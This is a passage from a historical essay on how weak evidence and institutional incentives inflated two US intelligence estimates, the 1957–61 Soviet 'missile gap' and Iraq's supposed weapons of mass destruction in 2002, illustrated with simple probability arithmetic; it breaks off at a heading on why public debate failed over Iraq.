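The Army and Navy estimates came closest each time, although other analysts had access to the same evidence. Those analysts distrusted the two services, with some reason. Both competed with the Air Force for money, so a small Soviet missile force suited them, just as a large one suited the Air Force. The head of naval intelligence had also refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. But by June 1961 the two services had a good argument, which suspicions about their motives did not answer. They wrote in a dissent that the pace of deployment would depend on when the Soviet Union developed a less cumbersome missile. The cumbersomeness of the existing missile turned out to be the main reason the Soviet Union had deployed so few.

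### Why the analysts expected so many

*Mirror-imaging* means assuming that an opponent has the goals and priorities one would have in its place. American analysts did this only in part. Few thought that Soviet leaders shared American goals, since most took it for granted that Moscow wanted the ability to destroy the United States. But they assumed it would build that ability as Americans would, with a large intercontinental force, efficient factories and a steady build-up. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, recalled in his memoirs that the Bison bomber could reach the United States but not return, and that its designers suggested landing in Mexico. He decided that the aircraft cost too much and added nothing to Soviet security.

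The SS-6 had comparable faults as a weapon. It was enormous, depended on the railways and burned a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. American analysts knew most of this by 1961. They still expected wide deployment, because the Soviet Union kept testing the missile and analysts thought its leaders would want an intercontinental force as soon as possible. Soviet leaders chose to deploy a handful and wait for a better design. Parkinson and Potter call analysts' ignorance of that decision the major flaw in the 1959 and 1960 estimates.

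Analysts also had a reason to lean towards high figures. Garthoff, who worked on these estimates, says they usually reasoned that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only result in too much insurance. In the State Department's August 1958 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the agencies again gave the figures of 100 and 500 missiles. They explained in a footnote that they had chosen the numbers arbitrarily to illustrate Soviet capacity, and that these did "not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles". A politician who remembered "500 missiles by 1961" was repeating an official worst-case figure without this footnote.

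Some of the estimators would have preferred not to give numbers. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that produced the NIEs, drafted a note for the CIA's director to use in briefing Congress, which the agency later filed with its *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). Kent wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal", and that for a less important weapon the agencies would have waited for more. Because the ICBM was the one threat the United States could not answer, they felt they had to give an estimate. Military planners did need a figure, but the demand for numbers was strongest where the evidence was weakest, and a range of launcher numbers looked much more solid than the evidence Kent described.

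Khrushchev made matters worse by bluffing. From 1957, Soviet statements suggested that the missile programme was far more advanced than it was. On 5 February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". CIA staff asked the government's radio-monitoring service to analyse such claims. In June, Proctor and his colleague Roland Inlow accepted as fact that mass production had begun. The boast worked partly because the tests and satellites were real, so mass production seemed like the next step in a visible programme. Khrushchev also had an obvious motive to exaggerate, since a reputation for having missiles could deter an attack and would cost much less than building them.

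By 1961 American analysts understood this motive. The CIA's June estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), noted that Soviet leaders had begun to exploit their missiles politically before any were operational, yet it still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers.

### One pause in testing, two opposite readings

Missile tests were the one part of the programme that the United States could watch closely, using radar in Turkey and intercepted signals from the rockets. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted only six ICBM firings, and then none for some time. That was surprisingly few if the Soviet Union was about to deploy 100 missiles.

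Officers in Air Force Intelligence suspected that the CIA was failing to detect tests or suppressing reports of them. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which built the American Atlas missile, passed the rumour to Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Secretary of the Air Force. In August 1958 Symington took Lanphier to see Dulles. An interagency committee then looked for the missing tests and found none. Its members suspected that Lanphier's sources had counted shorter-range missiles as ICBMs.

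Lanphier had a commercial interest in the Soviet programme being seen as large, but he also had a good argument. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was operational. He concluded that the count of six Soviet tests and the forecast of 100 Soviet missiles by 1959 or 1960 could not both be right. He doubted the test count, but it was the forecast that had almost no evidence behind it.

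The Air Force then argued that the long gap in testing during 1958 and 1959 occurred because the Soviet Union had no problems left to solve and was already deploying. The CIA, Army and Navy thought that it had run into difficulties. According to Garthoff, analysts recognised by 1961 that the difficulties were real. Before then, the pause alone was not enough to tell which reading was right, because testing can stop for a time whether a missile is finished or faulty. The Air Force position was still weak, because its officers had treated reports of extra tests, and then a lack of tests, as signs of a large force.

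A better approach was to say in advance how many tests a rapid programme would need. The Hyland panel, a group of outside missile specialists, had done this in November 1958, when it expected 20 to 30 more firings by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, it learned of only 15. It decided that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, and the next estimates adopted that view. The test count had corrected the panel's view of the pace, but it was very little help in estimating the final size of the force, and the panel thought that the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

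The revision also caused political trouble. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no missile gap. He explained that analysts now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build rather than what it could build. A year earlier, his predecessor had said that Moscow might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why officials had changed the "yardstick". Dulles answered that the lower figures reflected new evidence as well as a new method, but the senators remained sceptical. Because officials had publicised estimates of what the Soviet Union could build as a threat, an honest correction looked like an excuse for a small defence budget.

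### The difficulty of proving a negative

By 1960 the main question was whether the Soviet Union had a large missile force in areas the United States had not photographed. The United States could rule this out only by searching enough Soviet territory to show that the missile sites were not there.

The value of an unsuccessful search can be worked out. Suppose that an analyst gives a probability *p* that a large force exists, and that a search would find it with probability *c* if it did. The search can find nothing in two ways. Either the force exists and the search misses it, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *c*), or there is no such force, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. Together these come to 1 − *pc*. The probability that the force exists after the search has found nothing is therefore:

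*p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*)

How much a failed search should lower an analyst's belief that the force exists depends on how thorough the search was. An analyst who is 80 per cent sure beforehand has *p* = 0.8. If the search had an even chance of finding the force, the probability falls to 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67, and the analyst should still think the force more likely than not. If the search had a 90 per cent chance, the probability falls to 0.08 / 0.28, or 0.29, and the analyst should now think the force unlikely. A second, independent search with an even chance of success would lower the 0.67 to 0.5 if it also found nothing.

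Howard Stoertz, a CIA official who had worked on the estimates, reviewed them for the agency in 1968. He recalled that the estimators could not take a lack of firm evidence of deployment to mean that nothing had been deployed. This was a sensible warning against certainty but a bad rule for setting numbers, because an unsuccessful search is always some evidence of absence unless it had no chance of success.

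A search that finds no missile sites is stronger evidence against a large force than against a small one. In June 1961 the agencies thought that 50 to 100 launchers probably meant 10 to 15 complexes. If a search had covered half of the suitable territory and ten complexes had been placed independently at random across it, the chance of missing all ten would have been one in 1,024. The real chance was higher, because sites might cluster in one unphotographed region and early satellite pictures were hard to interpret. The analysts also thought they had reasonably good evidence for two to four complexes, though they could confirm none outside the test range.

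They wrote that the lack of confirmation could mean that Soviet security had worked and American coverage was too limited, or that the Soviet Union had deployed few missiles, and "we cannot be sure which is the case". Their figure of 50 to 100 rested partly on a judgement about how much they were likely to have missed. The Air Force cited the poor coverage as one of its reasons for a higher figure of at least 120. Poor coverage is a reason to keep an earlier estimate roughly where it was, but it cannot justify raising one.

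Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, went further and gave briefings arguing that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries. If concealment was that good, *c* was close to zero, and the analyst in the example would still be 80 per cent sure after any number of searches. Believers in red mercury protected their theory in much the same way, by treating each failed test as a test of a fake.

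### What closed the gap

The Air Force kept its list of suspected launch sites to itself until early 1960, when a committee chaired by an Air Force colonel demanded the evidence. The committee set up a group with members from the Army, Navy, Air Force, CIA and National Security Agency (NSA), which met from February and reported in April. A participant recalls in the NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that the group found only one operational ICBM site, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. The estimate then in force projected 35 missiles on launchers by mid-1960.

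According to Parkinson and Potter, the group confirmed one of about 95 suspected locations, Tyuratam. It rated none as probable and four as possible, left twelve undetermined, and judged the rest doubtful or ruled them out. A permanent successor group, this time chaired by an Air Force major, reviewed the evidence again at about six locations a day.

Inlow asked instead what a large Soviet missile programme would look like. He estimated from American experience that building 500 missiles on the expected schedule would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Limited photography might explain why nobody had found a launch site, but it was harder to explain why so much activity had left no other trace. American experience had misled analysts about Soviet plans, but it was a useful guide to the physical requirements of a missile programme.

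On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph the most suspicious areas, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. The agencies still could not agree on a single forecast in the August 1960 National Intelligence Estimate and recorded 36 dissenting footnotes.

The CIA's Corona satellite, which President Eisenhower had approved in 1958, solved this problem. Its first fully successful mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights, though in less detail. A December mission photographed an ICBM site for the first time. As coverage grew, interpreters found that many suspected sites had nothing to do with ICBMs and that others were at an early stage of construction. In the formula, the satellites raised *c*.

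Two other sources explained what the photographs showed. In October 1960 a new missile exploded at Tyuratam and killed many people, including the commander of the Soviet rocket forces. Moscow said he had died in a plane crash. American analysts worked out what had happened from unusual flights to the test range, a three-month halt in launches and agents' reports. They realised that the Soviet Union was already working on a replacement for the SS-6 and so had a reason not to build many SS-6s.

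The other source was Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the CIA and the British. In May 1961 the CIA circulated his statement that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force barely existed. He added that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. Moscow might have sent him to make the Americans complacent, so his statement became persuasive only when satellite evidence, which he did not control, supported it.

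On 21 September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet ICBM launchers, which was still too high. The Air Force still disagreed. In June it had forecast that the Soviet Union would have 1,450 ICBMs in 1966, but the Soviet force levelled off at 209 from 1963 to 1965 and did not reach 1,450 until 1971.

### Why the British were closer

British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but were more accurate about Soviet ICBMs. In 1959 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee thought the missile might enter service in 1961, while the Americans expected the first ones at the start of 1960. But the British also considered it possible that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of ICBMs by 1962, and they did worse on the medium-range missiles that could reach Britain. They overestimated heavy bombers too, expecting 400 by mid-1958, while the Americans expected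 600.

Most of the difference came from assumptions. The British allowed more time between testing a missile and deploying it. They also had a report that Moscow had slowed the ICBM programme to prioritise space flights, so they did not treat each satellite as proof of progress on the ICBM. In January 1960 the committee wrote that Khrushchev "frequently exaggerates" his missile achievements. It checked Soviet boasts against the technical evidence and rejected some of them.

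British officials also had less at stake. No British service needed a large Soviet ICBM force to justify its budget, and the missile mainly threatened the United States. This probably helped them stay calm, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since the British also made serious errors about threats to Britain. The comparison shows more clearly that competent analysts could look at the same evidence and expect a slower Soviet programme than the Americans did.

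### The 1960 election and the American build-up

Senator John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a major issue in his 1960 presidential campaign and blamed the Eisenhower administration for it. The NSA participant defends him by saying that he was repeating the intelligence agencies' estimates. When Americans voted, those estimates still allowed for 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961. According to Kaplan, however, most Democrats in Congress had heard only the Air Force figures and did not know how widely the agencies disagreed. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) counts the scare among the influences on the election. The result was so close that almost any issue could have tipped it, so nobody can show that this one did.

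Eisenhower was less worried, partly because he had checked the agencies' record. When the charges began in 1958, he asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster went through the old estimates and found the assumptions about a second factory and production rates. This gave the president good grounds for doubting a similar forecast about missiles. His best evidence came from the U-2 flights, which were secret, so he could not use it in public.

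The doubts also failed to reach people who advised on strategy. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, stopped receiving the NIEs after 1958 and got its figures from the Air Force. As a precaution, its analysts tested their conclusions against a Soviet attack with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. They did not know that other services expected only 50, so their conclusion that American bomber bases were dangerously exposed seemed to them to hold in every reasonable case. This is *layering*, in which people build a judgement on earlier judgements and lose the doubts attached to them.

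The United States responded to the Soviet successes of 1957 by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Bird and Bird find that America was ahead in missiles by 1961, and probably as early as 1959. Some of this spending was still justified, because a country facing its first ICBMs had reason to make its own forces harder to destroy, whether the opponent had 50 missiles or 500. The forecasts mattered more for deciding how many weapons to buy and how quickly. Garthoff adds that the analysts hardly considered how Moscow might react to the American build-up. American missiles may have been one cause of the later growth of the Soviet force, so that growth does little to vindicate the Air Force.

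How far the estimates were responsible for the scare is still disputed. In his 1968 review, Stoertz argued that they "contributed" to it but "did not cause it". He blamed the shock of the Soviet missile and space successes, and public comparisons of future Soviet forces with planned American ones. The agencies neither published their estimates nor made such comparisons. Stoertz was defending work he had taken part in, but the timing partly supports him. The estimates rose after Sputnik, when the agencies still had almost no evidence about production, so the same shock seems to have influenced both the analysts and the public.

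The estimates still gave the alarm official numbers and dates, and Stoertz accepted that both critics and defenders of the administration used them. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes that a range is a reasonable way to express uncertainty, but that it lets politicians stress whichever end suits them. It finds a similar problem in a 1999 NIE on foreign missiles. The agencies separated what other countries "could" do from what they would "most likely" do, which their predecessors had failed to do in 1957, but they put the worst case first.

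## How weak sources became a confident judgement about Iraq's weapons

In the late 1990s American intelligence agencies wrote that Iraq could have biological weapons, but in a National Intelligence Estimate in October 2002 they wrote that it "has" them. They drafted the estimate in under three weeks because senators wanted it before voting on whether to authorise a war. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had got rid of its weapons more than ten years earlier.

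The fullest accounts of the error are the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed and Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb led. The table compares the agencies' main judgements with the Survey Group's findings, as the commission reports them.

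| Subject | Agencies' judgement, October 2002 | Survey Group's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq had restarted its programme and, if unchecked, would probably have a weapon within the decade (moderate confidence) | Iraq had not tried to restart it after 1991, and its ability to do so had decayed |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons, and mobile plants to make more (high confidence) | Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992; no sign of mobile plants |
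| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 tonnes (high confidence) | Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991; only old munitions turned up |
| Drones | Probably for delivering biological agents | For reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
| Missiles | Some exceeded the UN's 150-kilometre limit; Iraq had also hidden up to a few dozen Scuds | Some did exceed the limit; Iraq had no Scuds after 1991 |

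The agencies did best on missile ranges, which they could partly measure from outside the country. On the other subjects they had very little recent information and relied mostly on a few doubtful pieces of evidence.

### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. He said Iraq had moved its biological weapons production into vehicles to hide it from inspectors. German intelligence officers questioned him but would not let the Americans do so. They passed his statements to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, which distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

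The DIA's collectors did not try to check whether he was credible. They saw themselves as a "conduit" and left that to analysts, who could judge whether his story was consistent and technically possible, but not whether he had been where he said he was.

The agencies' wording became firmer anyway. In December 2000 they attributed the claim to a single source and warned that they could not confirm Iraq had produced any agents. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three agents. In September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile plants.

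The CIA had been hearing doubts about Curveball since May 2000, when an American official met him for a medical check. The Germans had said he spoke no English, but his English was excellent, and he seemed hungover. In April 2002 a second foreign intelligence service told the CIA that it believed much of his story but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. The most concrete objection came from satellite pictures, which showed a wall across the path he said the vehicles used. Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to mislead anyone studying the pictures.

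CIA officers did not share their messages about his behaviour with analysts at other agencies. The estimate's drafters called him "credible", apparently meaning only that his account was technically plausible. They did not mention that no American intelligence officer had questioned him.

The warnings became more serious after the estimate appeared. A CIA division chief recalled a lunch that autumn at which a German official told him that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be a fabricator. On 19 December one of the chief's subordinates argued at a CIA meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst answered that Curveball's information was detailed, accurate and supported by another source. The official who had called the meeting considered the analyst the leading expert on the case, and wrote in his summary that the agencies had judged Curveball credible after an "exhaustive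 review". He mentioned only later that the Germans might be lowering their opinion of him.

Witnesses disagree about where the warnings stopped. The division chief said he had warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, in person, and Tenet by telephone the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the UN Security Council. McLaughlin did not remember any such meeting, and Tenet said they had not discussed Curveball on the call. The WMD Commission found that the criticism became milder when officers put it in writing and as it rose through the hierarchy. It found no evidence that anyone passed the doubts to Powell.

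On 5 February 2003 Powell held up a vial of powder and told the Council that Iraq had biological weapons. According to the National Security Archive, both American investigations traced this claim mainly to Curveball.

After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. He also claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but he was abroad at the time. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and the agency withdrew his reports that May. The officers suspected that he had invented the story to win permanent asylum. The programme was a hoax capability, and Curveball, like many sellers of red mercury, had never had to let a sceptical buyer examine what he was offering.

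### Why a hundred reports can be worth one

In the estimate, the agencies attributed their claim about the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". Besides Curveball, there were three sources, each with one report. One retracted his story after the war. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown. The DIA had warned other agencies in May 2002 that this second man was a fabricator, but it had not withdrawn his report. Analysts began using the report again in July, and Powell repeated its claim at the UN. A DIA official who knew of the warning attended the meetings at which Powell checked his speech, but did not realise that the claim came from the same man.

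A little arithmetic shows why it matters whether reports are independent. Suppose that an analyst thinks it equally likely that the weapons do and do not exist, which makes the odds 1 to 1. A report then arrives that is three times likelier if they exist than if they do not. The analyst should multiply the odds by three. After three independent reports of this kind, the odds are:

1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

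That is 27 to 1, or a probability of about 96 per cent. But if the second and third reports only repeat the first, they would have arrived whether or not the weapons existed. Each then multiplies the odds by one:

1 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 3

The odds of being right are 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. An analyst who mistakes the copies for independent reports will put the chance of error at one in 28 when it is really one in four.

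Reports are independent if, whatever the truth is, a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. A hundred reports from one man are not independent, because a single motive for lying could affect them all. They can still be useful, since a liar who gives more detail has more chances to contradict the facts. Curveball contradicted them when he described vehicles driving through a spot blocked by a wall, but the analysts explained the contradiction away.

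Separate sources can also share an error if they have read the same documents or talked to the same people. Curveball's critics inside the CIA raised a related objection to the evidence that seemed to support him. They said it confirmed that he had been to a site he described, but not that he knew of any weapons work there, and that he could have learned some of the other confirmed details from public sources.

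Curveball's influence spread beyond biological weapons. One CIA analyst told the WMD Commission that much of the agencies' confidence about chemical weapons "was built on" their confidence about biological ones. The commission also criticised the President's Daily Brief, a set of short intelligence articles for the president, because repeated items on one subject seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from the same source. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports the commission's conclusion that having no human sources is better than "being seduced" by one who lies.

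### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium alloy tubes. CIA analysts concluded that Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at great speed to concentrate the form a bomb needs. The Department of Energy, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were more likely to be casings for an 81-millimetre artillery rocket. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed with the department.

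The evidence fitted the rocket explanation very well. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 about rockets whose tubes had the same dimensions and alloy, and the Department of Energy had circulated the details in August 2001. Centrifuges made from the new tubes would have had only a quarter or a fifth of the capacity of a prototype Iraq built before 1991. The order was large enough for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, and the department pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run so many.

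The CIA's best argument that the tubes had a nuclear use was that Iraq had demanded more precision than a simple rocket should need. The Survey Group later found this puzzling too, because Iraq had accepted less precise tubes from its own factories for the same rocket. It attributed the demand to Iraqi engineers who, under pressure to fix inaccurate rockets quickly, had tightened the specifications without working out what was wrong. An analyst in 2002 could not have known this and had some reason to keep considering a nuclear explanation.

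But CIA officials turned down a chance to test it. In September 2002 an officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. It was also more confident because the US Army's rocket specialists had called a rocket use "highly unlikely". The two main specialists later said they had not known the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket.

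All the agencies agreed that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges, and many analysts treated this agreement as evidence that it would. They needed to know how much more likely Iraq was to order these particular tubes for centrifuges than for rockets, and an exact match with an existing rocket pointed strongly to rockets. When Iraq itself said the tubes were for rockets, CIA analysts called this a "cover story". Iraq's statement, like the official denials of red mercury, was no evidence either way.

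In this case the doubts did get into the estimate. The Department of Energy and the State Department recorded their disagreement about the tubes, and the CIA told senior officials that the agencies were divided. The doubts were missing from public statements. On 8 September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". In his State of the Union address the following January, Bush called them suitable for nuclear weapons production and did not mention rockets. Heather Wilson, a member of Congress, had heard about the dispute in secret briefings before the October vote on the war. She later said she could not reveal it because it was classified.

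### The forged papers from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002, Italian military intelligence sent the CIA three reports that Niger planned to sell uranium to Iraq. One included the text of a supposed agreement for 500 tons, which was a forgery. After Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. A former prime minister of Niger told Wilson that he knew of no such contract. He also said that in 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he had taken to mean uranium. The trip weakened the claim of a sale but did not rule out that Iraq had been interested in buying.

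At first the agencies handled the story with some care. They mentioned it in the estimate but left it out of the key judgements, and only the Department of Energy gave it much weight as a sign of a nuclear programme. The State Department's analysts recorded their doubts. In early October Tenet asked the White House to remove a similar claim from Bush's upcoming speech in Cincinnati, and Bush gave the speech without it.

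On 9 October an Italian journalist gave the papers themselves to the American embassy in Rome. The State Department's analysts soon told other agencies that they seriously doubted the papers were authentic. CIA officers who received a set did not keep copies or send them to headquarters, and the agency's weapons analysts did not obtain them for months. In January 2003 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked what evidence there was of a nuclear programme besides the tubes. The analysts cited the reports of uranium purchases and left out the doubts.

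On 28 January Bush told Congress that the British government "has learned" that Saddam had recently sought uranium in Africa. Nobody in the intelligence agencies had asked him to drop the line. When the IAEA received the Niger papers, its staff quickly recognised them as forgeries. One paper referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Doubts about the Niger claim had reached the White House, which those about Curveball had not, but officials lost track of them within four months.

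The British claim is still in dispute. Lord Butler's review called it well founded, because Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999 and Britain had other intelligence that they wanted uranium. But the IAEA said in 2004 that it had received no information that appeared to be based on anything but the forgeries. Iraq's former head of uranium enrichment told the Survey Group that the 1999 visit was to invite Niger's president to Iraq. The group found only one offer of uranium to Iraq after 1991, from a Ugandan businessman in 2001, and Iraq seems to have refused it.

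### From tanker trucks to 500 tonnes

The estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons is one of the examples of layering that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found. Analysts built each judgement on the one before and dropped the doubts:

1. Satellite pictures showed a distinctive type of tanker truck at ammunition depots. Iraq had used such trucks when it moved chemical weapons in the 1980s, so the trucks were probably moving them again.
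2. There were so many trucks that Iraqi forces must already have the weapons.
3. If the forces had them, Iraq must have resumed production within the past year.

Suppose each inference has an 80 per cent chance of being right if the one before it is right. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. If the first inference was wrong, Iraq might still have resumed production, but the trucks would not be evidence of it. The agencies nevertheless stated as fact that production had resumed.

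The first inference failed when imagery specialists re-examined one of the most suspicious sites after the war and saw ordinary maintenance and supply work. The WMD Commission noted that such trucks might have been used to carry water or fight fires. Even the apparent rise in activity may have been an illusion, because analysts began to notice more trucks in March 2002, the month the United States started photographing many more Iraqi sites. For some of the depots, analysts had no earlier series of regular pictures for comparison.

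The tonnage estimate had a similar history. In 1999 the agencies estimated that Iraq held between 10 and 100 tonnes, largely because its accounts of old weapons did not add up. In 2002 they used 100 tonnes as the minimum. They set the maximum at 500 after considering, among other things, how much Iraq had owned before 1991 and how much it could deliver. They admitted in the same sentence as these figures that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile, but a reader would more easily remember the numbers.

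### Why Iraq looked guilty

The agencies had good reasons for their initial suspicion. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before 1991, and had obstructed UN inspectors until they left in 1998. It also could not prove what had happened to many of its old weapons, because Saddam had ordered their secret destruction in 1991 to stop inspectors from finding them, and his officials had kept poor records.

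In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected. Iraq then released many documents it had hidden. The release was a real step towards openness, but it convinced inspectors that Iraq had been deceiving them and might still be doing so.

Saddam wanted the UN to lift its economic sanctions, which required him to show that he had disarmed, but he also wanted Iran and other enemies to fear that he had not. Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group, wrote that Saddam saw weapons of mass destruction as one of several tools for his ambitions and "not an end in itself" (Special Advisor to the DCI, 2004). The group concluded that his priority was to end sanctions and that he hoped to resume at least his chemical programme later. Meanwhile he bluffed by staying ambiguous about whether he had the weapons, even while his government truthfully denied having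 them. His generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that there were none, and some still did not believe it when the invasion began.

Only a few Iraqis knew that Saddam had decided to destroy his weapons, so American analysts could hardly have discovered it. They could have considered the possibility, but in 12 years the agencies did not produce one paper on whether he might have done so. They took the lack of evidence as a sign that he was good at hiding his weapons. In one memorandum, CIA officials wrote that years of fruitless searches for the mobile plants "indicate they are well hidden". Analysts also treated Iraq's use of front companies as a sign of weapons work, although Iraq also used them to import harmless goods without going through the UN's slow approval process.

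UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, which gave the agencies a chance to test their judgement. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He reported that the tubes were probably for rockets and that the Niger papers were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said his teams had found no evidence of mobile production plants. They had found a few empty chemical warheads, and missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq had begun to destroy under their supervision. Blix still could not account for all of Iraq's old anthrax and nerve agent, and he said the remaining work would take months.

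Finding nothing did not prove that Iraq had disarmed, but it should have made the agencies less confident, as with the search for Soviet missile sites, especially since they had named some of the places searched. Inspectors found no weapons work at the Amiriyah vaccine institute, which the agencies had listed as a suspected biological weapons plant. CIA analysts discounted that finding because the inspectors were inexperienced. They also suggested that Iraq was fooling the IAEA about the tubes. The invasion began on 20 March.

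### The inquiries and the dispute over pressure

The official inquiries largely agree about the intelligence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that most of the estimate's major judgements were overstated or unsupported. It blamed "group think", a shared assumption so strong that nobody organised a formal challenge to it. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* records that the committee's nine Republicans and eight Democrats all approved the report, though they left some of the more divisive questions for later. The WMD Commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements. In Britain, Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into the war agreed in 2016 with Butler's criticism of the public dossier, concluding that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. It also found that neither British ministers nor their intelligence assessors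 had examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons.

It is harder to tell whether political pressure distorted the American estimate. The Senate committee and the WMD Commission both found no evidence that it did, and the analysts the commission interviewed all denied changing a judgement because of it. Analysts might be reluctant to admit this, but the dates partly support their denials. The agencies began raising their estimate of Iraq's biological weapons in 2000, before Bush took office, and the argument over the tubes began in 2001. The State Department's analysts also maintained their dissent as war approached.

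Critics point to the sudden shift from earlier assessments in October 2002, which, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004), "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. After the commission reported, the Carnegie Endowment (2005) pointed to two CIA analysts who had lost their positions for "causing waves" when they questioned Curveball's reliability. At least one of them raised these doubts after the invasion, so their treatment cannot explain the estimate, but it does show that a CIA analyst could have reason to keep quiet.

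Before the war, the Department of Energy rejected the main evidence for a nuclear programme, the tubes, but still agreed that Iraq had restarted one. Its representative told the commission that nobody had applied pressure, but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and dispute that conclusion. An agency can conform without being ordered to, and investigators who ask only about orders will miss it.

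The commission also had no authority to examine how politicians used the intelligence, as SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* notes. The Senate committee addressed this in 2008. Its chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said in a statement quoted in FAS's *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel* that the administration had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent". In its detailed findings, however, the committee concluded that officials' statements about biological weapons generally matched what the agencies told them. Their statements about a nuclear programme matched the majority view but left out the disagreements.

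Robert Jervis thought pressure was a poor explanation for the central error. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war, including France and Germany, also suspected that Iraq had kept weapons. When the White House pressed for evidence of an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda, the CIA largely resisted. Jervis considered the agencies' reading of Saddam the most plausible one, so he thought better analysis would have made them less certain but would not have led them to the opposite conclusion. The commission nearly agreed, because it thought even a careful study of Saddam's position would probably have led to the same mistake.

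Jervis's argument is persuasive for October 2002, but less so for the following March. By then inspectors had visited suspected sites, the Niger papers had been discredited and CIA officers had warned that Curveball might be a fabricator. Analysts who had been 75 per cent sure in October would have had good reason to lower that figure. Instead of giving a probability, the agencies had written "has" and "high confidence", and they treated most of the new evidence as further proof of Iraqi deception. Nobody can say whether a more doubtful estimate would have prevented the war, but it would have given Congress and the president a reason to wait for the inspectors to finish.

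## Who gains from a larger threat, and why debate does not always correct it

American support for invading Iraq rose from about 50 per cent in August 2002 to 66 per cent in March 2003, according to polls that Kaufmann collected. During those months government analysts recorded their doubts and UN inspectors reported finding no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Many political scientists would have expected support to fall. They argue that democracies have a "marketplace of ideas", in which a weak case for war should lose support once opponents, journalists and independent experts have examined it. Voters have reason to listen to these critics because they bear the burden of wars.

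### Why the market failed over Iraq

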